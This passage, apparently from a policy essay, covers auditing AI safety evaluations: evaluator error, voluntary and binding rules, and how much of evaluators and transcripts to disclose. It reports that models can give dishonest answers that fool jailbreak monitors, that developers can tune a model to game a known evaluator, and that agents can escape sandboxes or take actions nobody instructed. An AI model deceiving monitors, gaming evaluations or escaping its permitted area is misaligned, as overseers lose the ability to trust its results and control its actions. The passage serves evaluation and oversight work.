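Their longer example, an invented paper, shows how easily evaluator error can be left out of a conclusion. The paper claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. A confidential panel finds the claim adequately supported, but notes that the evaluator disagreed with most human reviewers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample and that the paper didn't include this in its threshold calculation. At the same rate, the whole test would have about 190 disputed verdicts. That wouldn't matter if the model scored far below the threshold, but it could overturn the claim if the score was within 8 points of it. The example doesn't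 give the score, so a reader can't tell whether the panel was right.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, focus on the auditor's access and independence. They want auditors to choose their own measures and to see confidential material under secure conditions. They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A finding from an escape audit, for example, could lapse when the developer replaces the tested model or when human readers discover that the evaluator missed a new type of attack.

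### Which of these bind anyone

None of these four documents has legal force. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes AI 800-2, a draft guide that is also voluntary. NIST released the draft for comment on 30 January 2026, and the International Network builds on it.

European law comes closest to a binding rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The EU's code of practice for such models is more specific, and its Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's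 duties. Nobody can reproduce an escape rate without knowing which evaluator produced it, so the reproducibility requirement arguably covers the evaluator version.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US agencies published ten practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. A success on SandboxEscapeBench would not count as such an incident, because the operator ordered the escape, but UK AISI's incident probably would. The agencies advise operators to plant markers that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and to have people and AI systems attack the monitors. Such tests can also supply the sensitivity figure an auditor needs before claiming to have found no escapes. The practices are voluntary, but the agencies remind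 operators to obey any reporting laws that already apply.

### The dispute over disclosure

A developer who knows exactly how an evaluator works can train a model to satisfy it. If a release depended on an evaluator that, like GPT-4 Turbo, favoured apologies, a developer might lower the escape rate by teaching the model to apologise before giving the harmful answer. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against this kind of gaming. They also want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but an auditor can't fully achieve both goals.

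Keeping an evaluator secret protects less than it seems to, because a developer that audits its own models already knows the evaluator. The developer can still tune to it, while outsiders can't check the result. Models may also mislead an undisclosed evaluator. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Panfilov and colleagues in which frontier models produced dishonest answers that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor tested.

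A second evaluator that the developer never sees offers better protection. Suppose last year's escape rate was 10% when measured with the public evaluator and 11% with the hidden one, and this year's rates are 3% and 10%. The rate fell mainly on the public evaluator, which suggests that the developer tuned the model to it, deliberately or not. The new model might instead fail in a style that the public evaluator detects poorly, so people should read the transcripts that only the hidden evaluator flagged.

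Publishing transcripts carries different risks. The transcript of a successful jailbreak contains a working attack and a harmful answer, and the transcript of a sandbox escape may reveal an unpatched software flaw. Other transcripts include personal data or trade secrets. Publishing only the verdicts avoids most of this risk and still lets readers calculate the disagreement rate, but they can't check whether any verdict is correct.

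That requires someone independent to read the transcripts. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave sensitive details out of a public report if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that party's statement. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. Authors publish their material by default. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel reviews the material instead. If even the panel can't see it, the authors may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

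Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper, and they would begin with at most five papers per conference. They acknowledge that few people are qualified to review and that some of them have ties to the companies under review. They would therefore exclude academics with recent funding from those companies and anyone who has recently written papers with the authors, which protects independence but leaves even fewer reviewers.

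Another objection is that strict rules would lead companies to publish their results elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the credibility of peer review, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even to a confidential panel is itself informative. This reply is weaker for escape results, since companies already publish many of them in their own reports, where a conference has no authority.

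When the material has to stay private, the auditor can easily guard against later changes by publishing a hash of the evaluator's instructions before the test and a hash of the transcripts straight after it. If she later shows the files to a reviewer, he can check that nobody has changed them since. For short files, she should add a long random string before hashing. Otherwise anyone could hash the words "escape" and "no escape" and see which one matches a hidden verdict. She should also commit to a single set of instructions, because if she published hashes for five sets and later revealed only the one that gave the lowest escape rate, its hash would still match.
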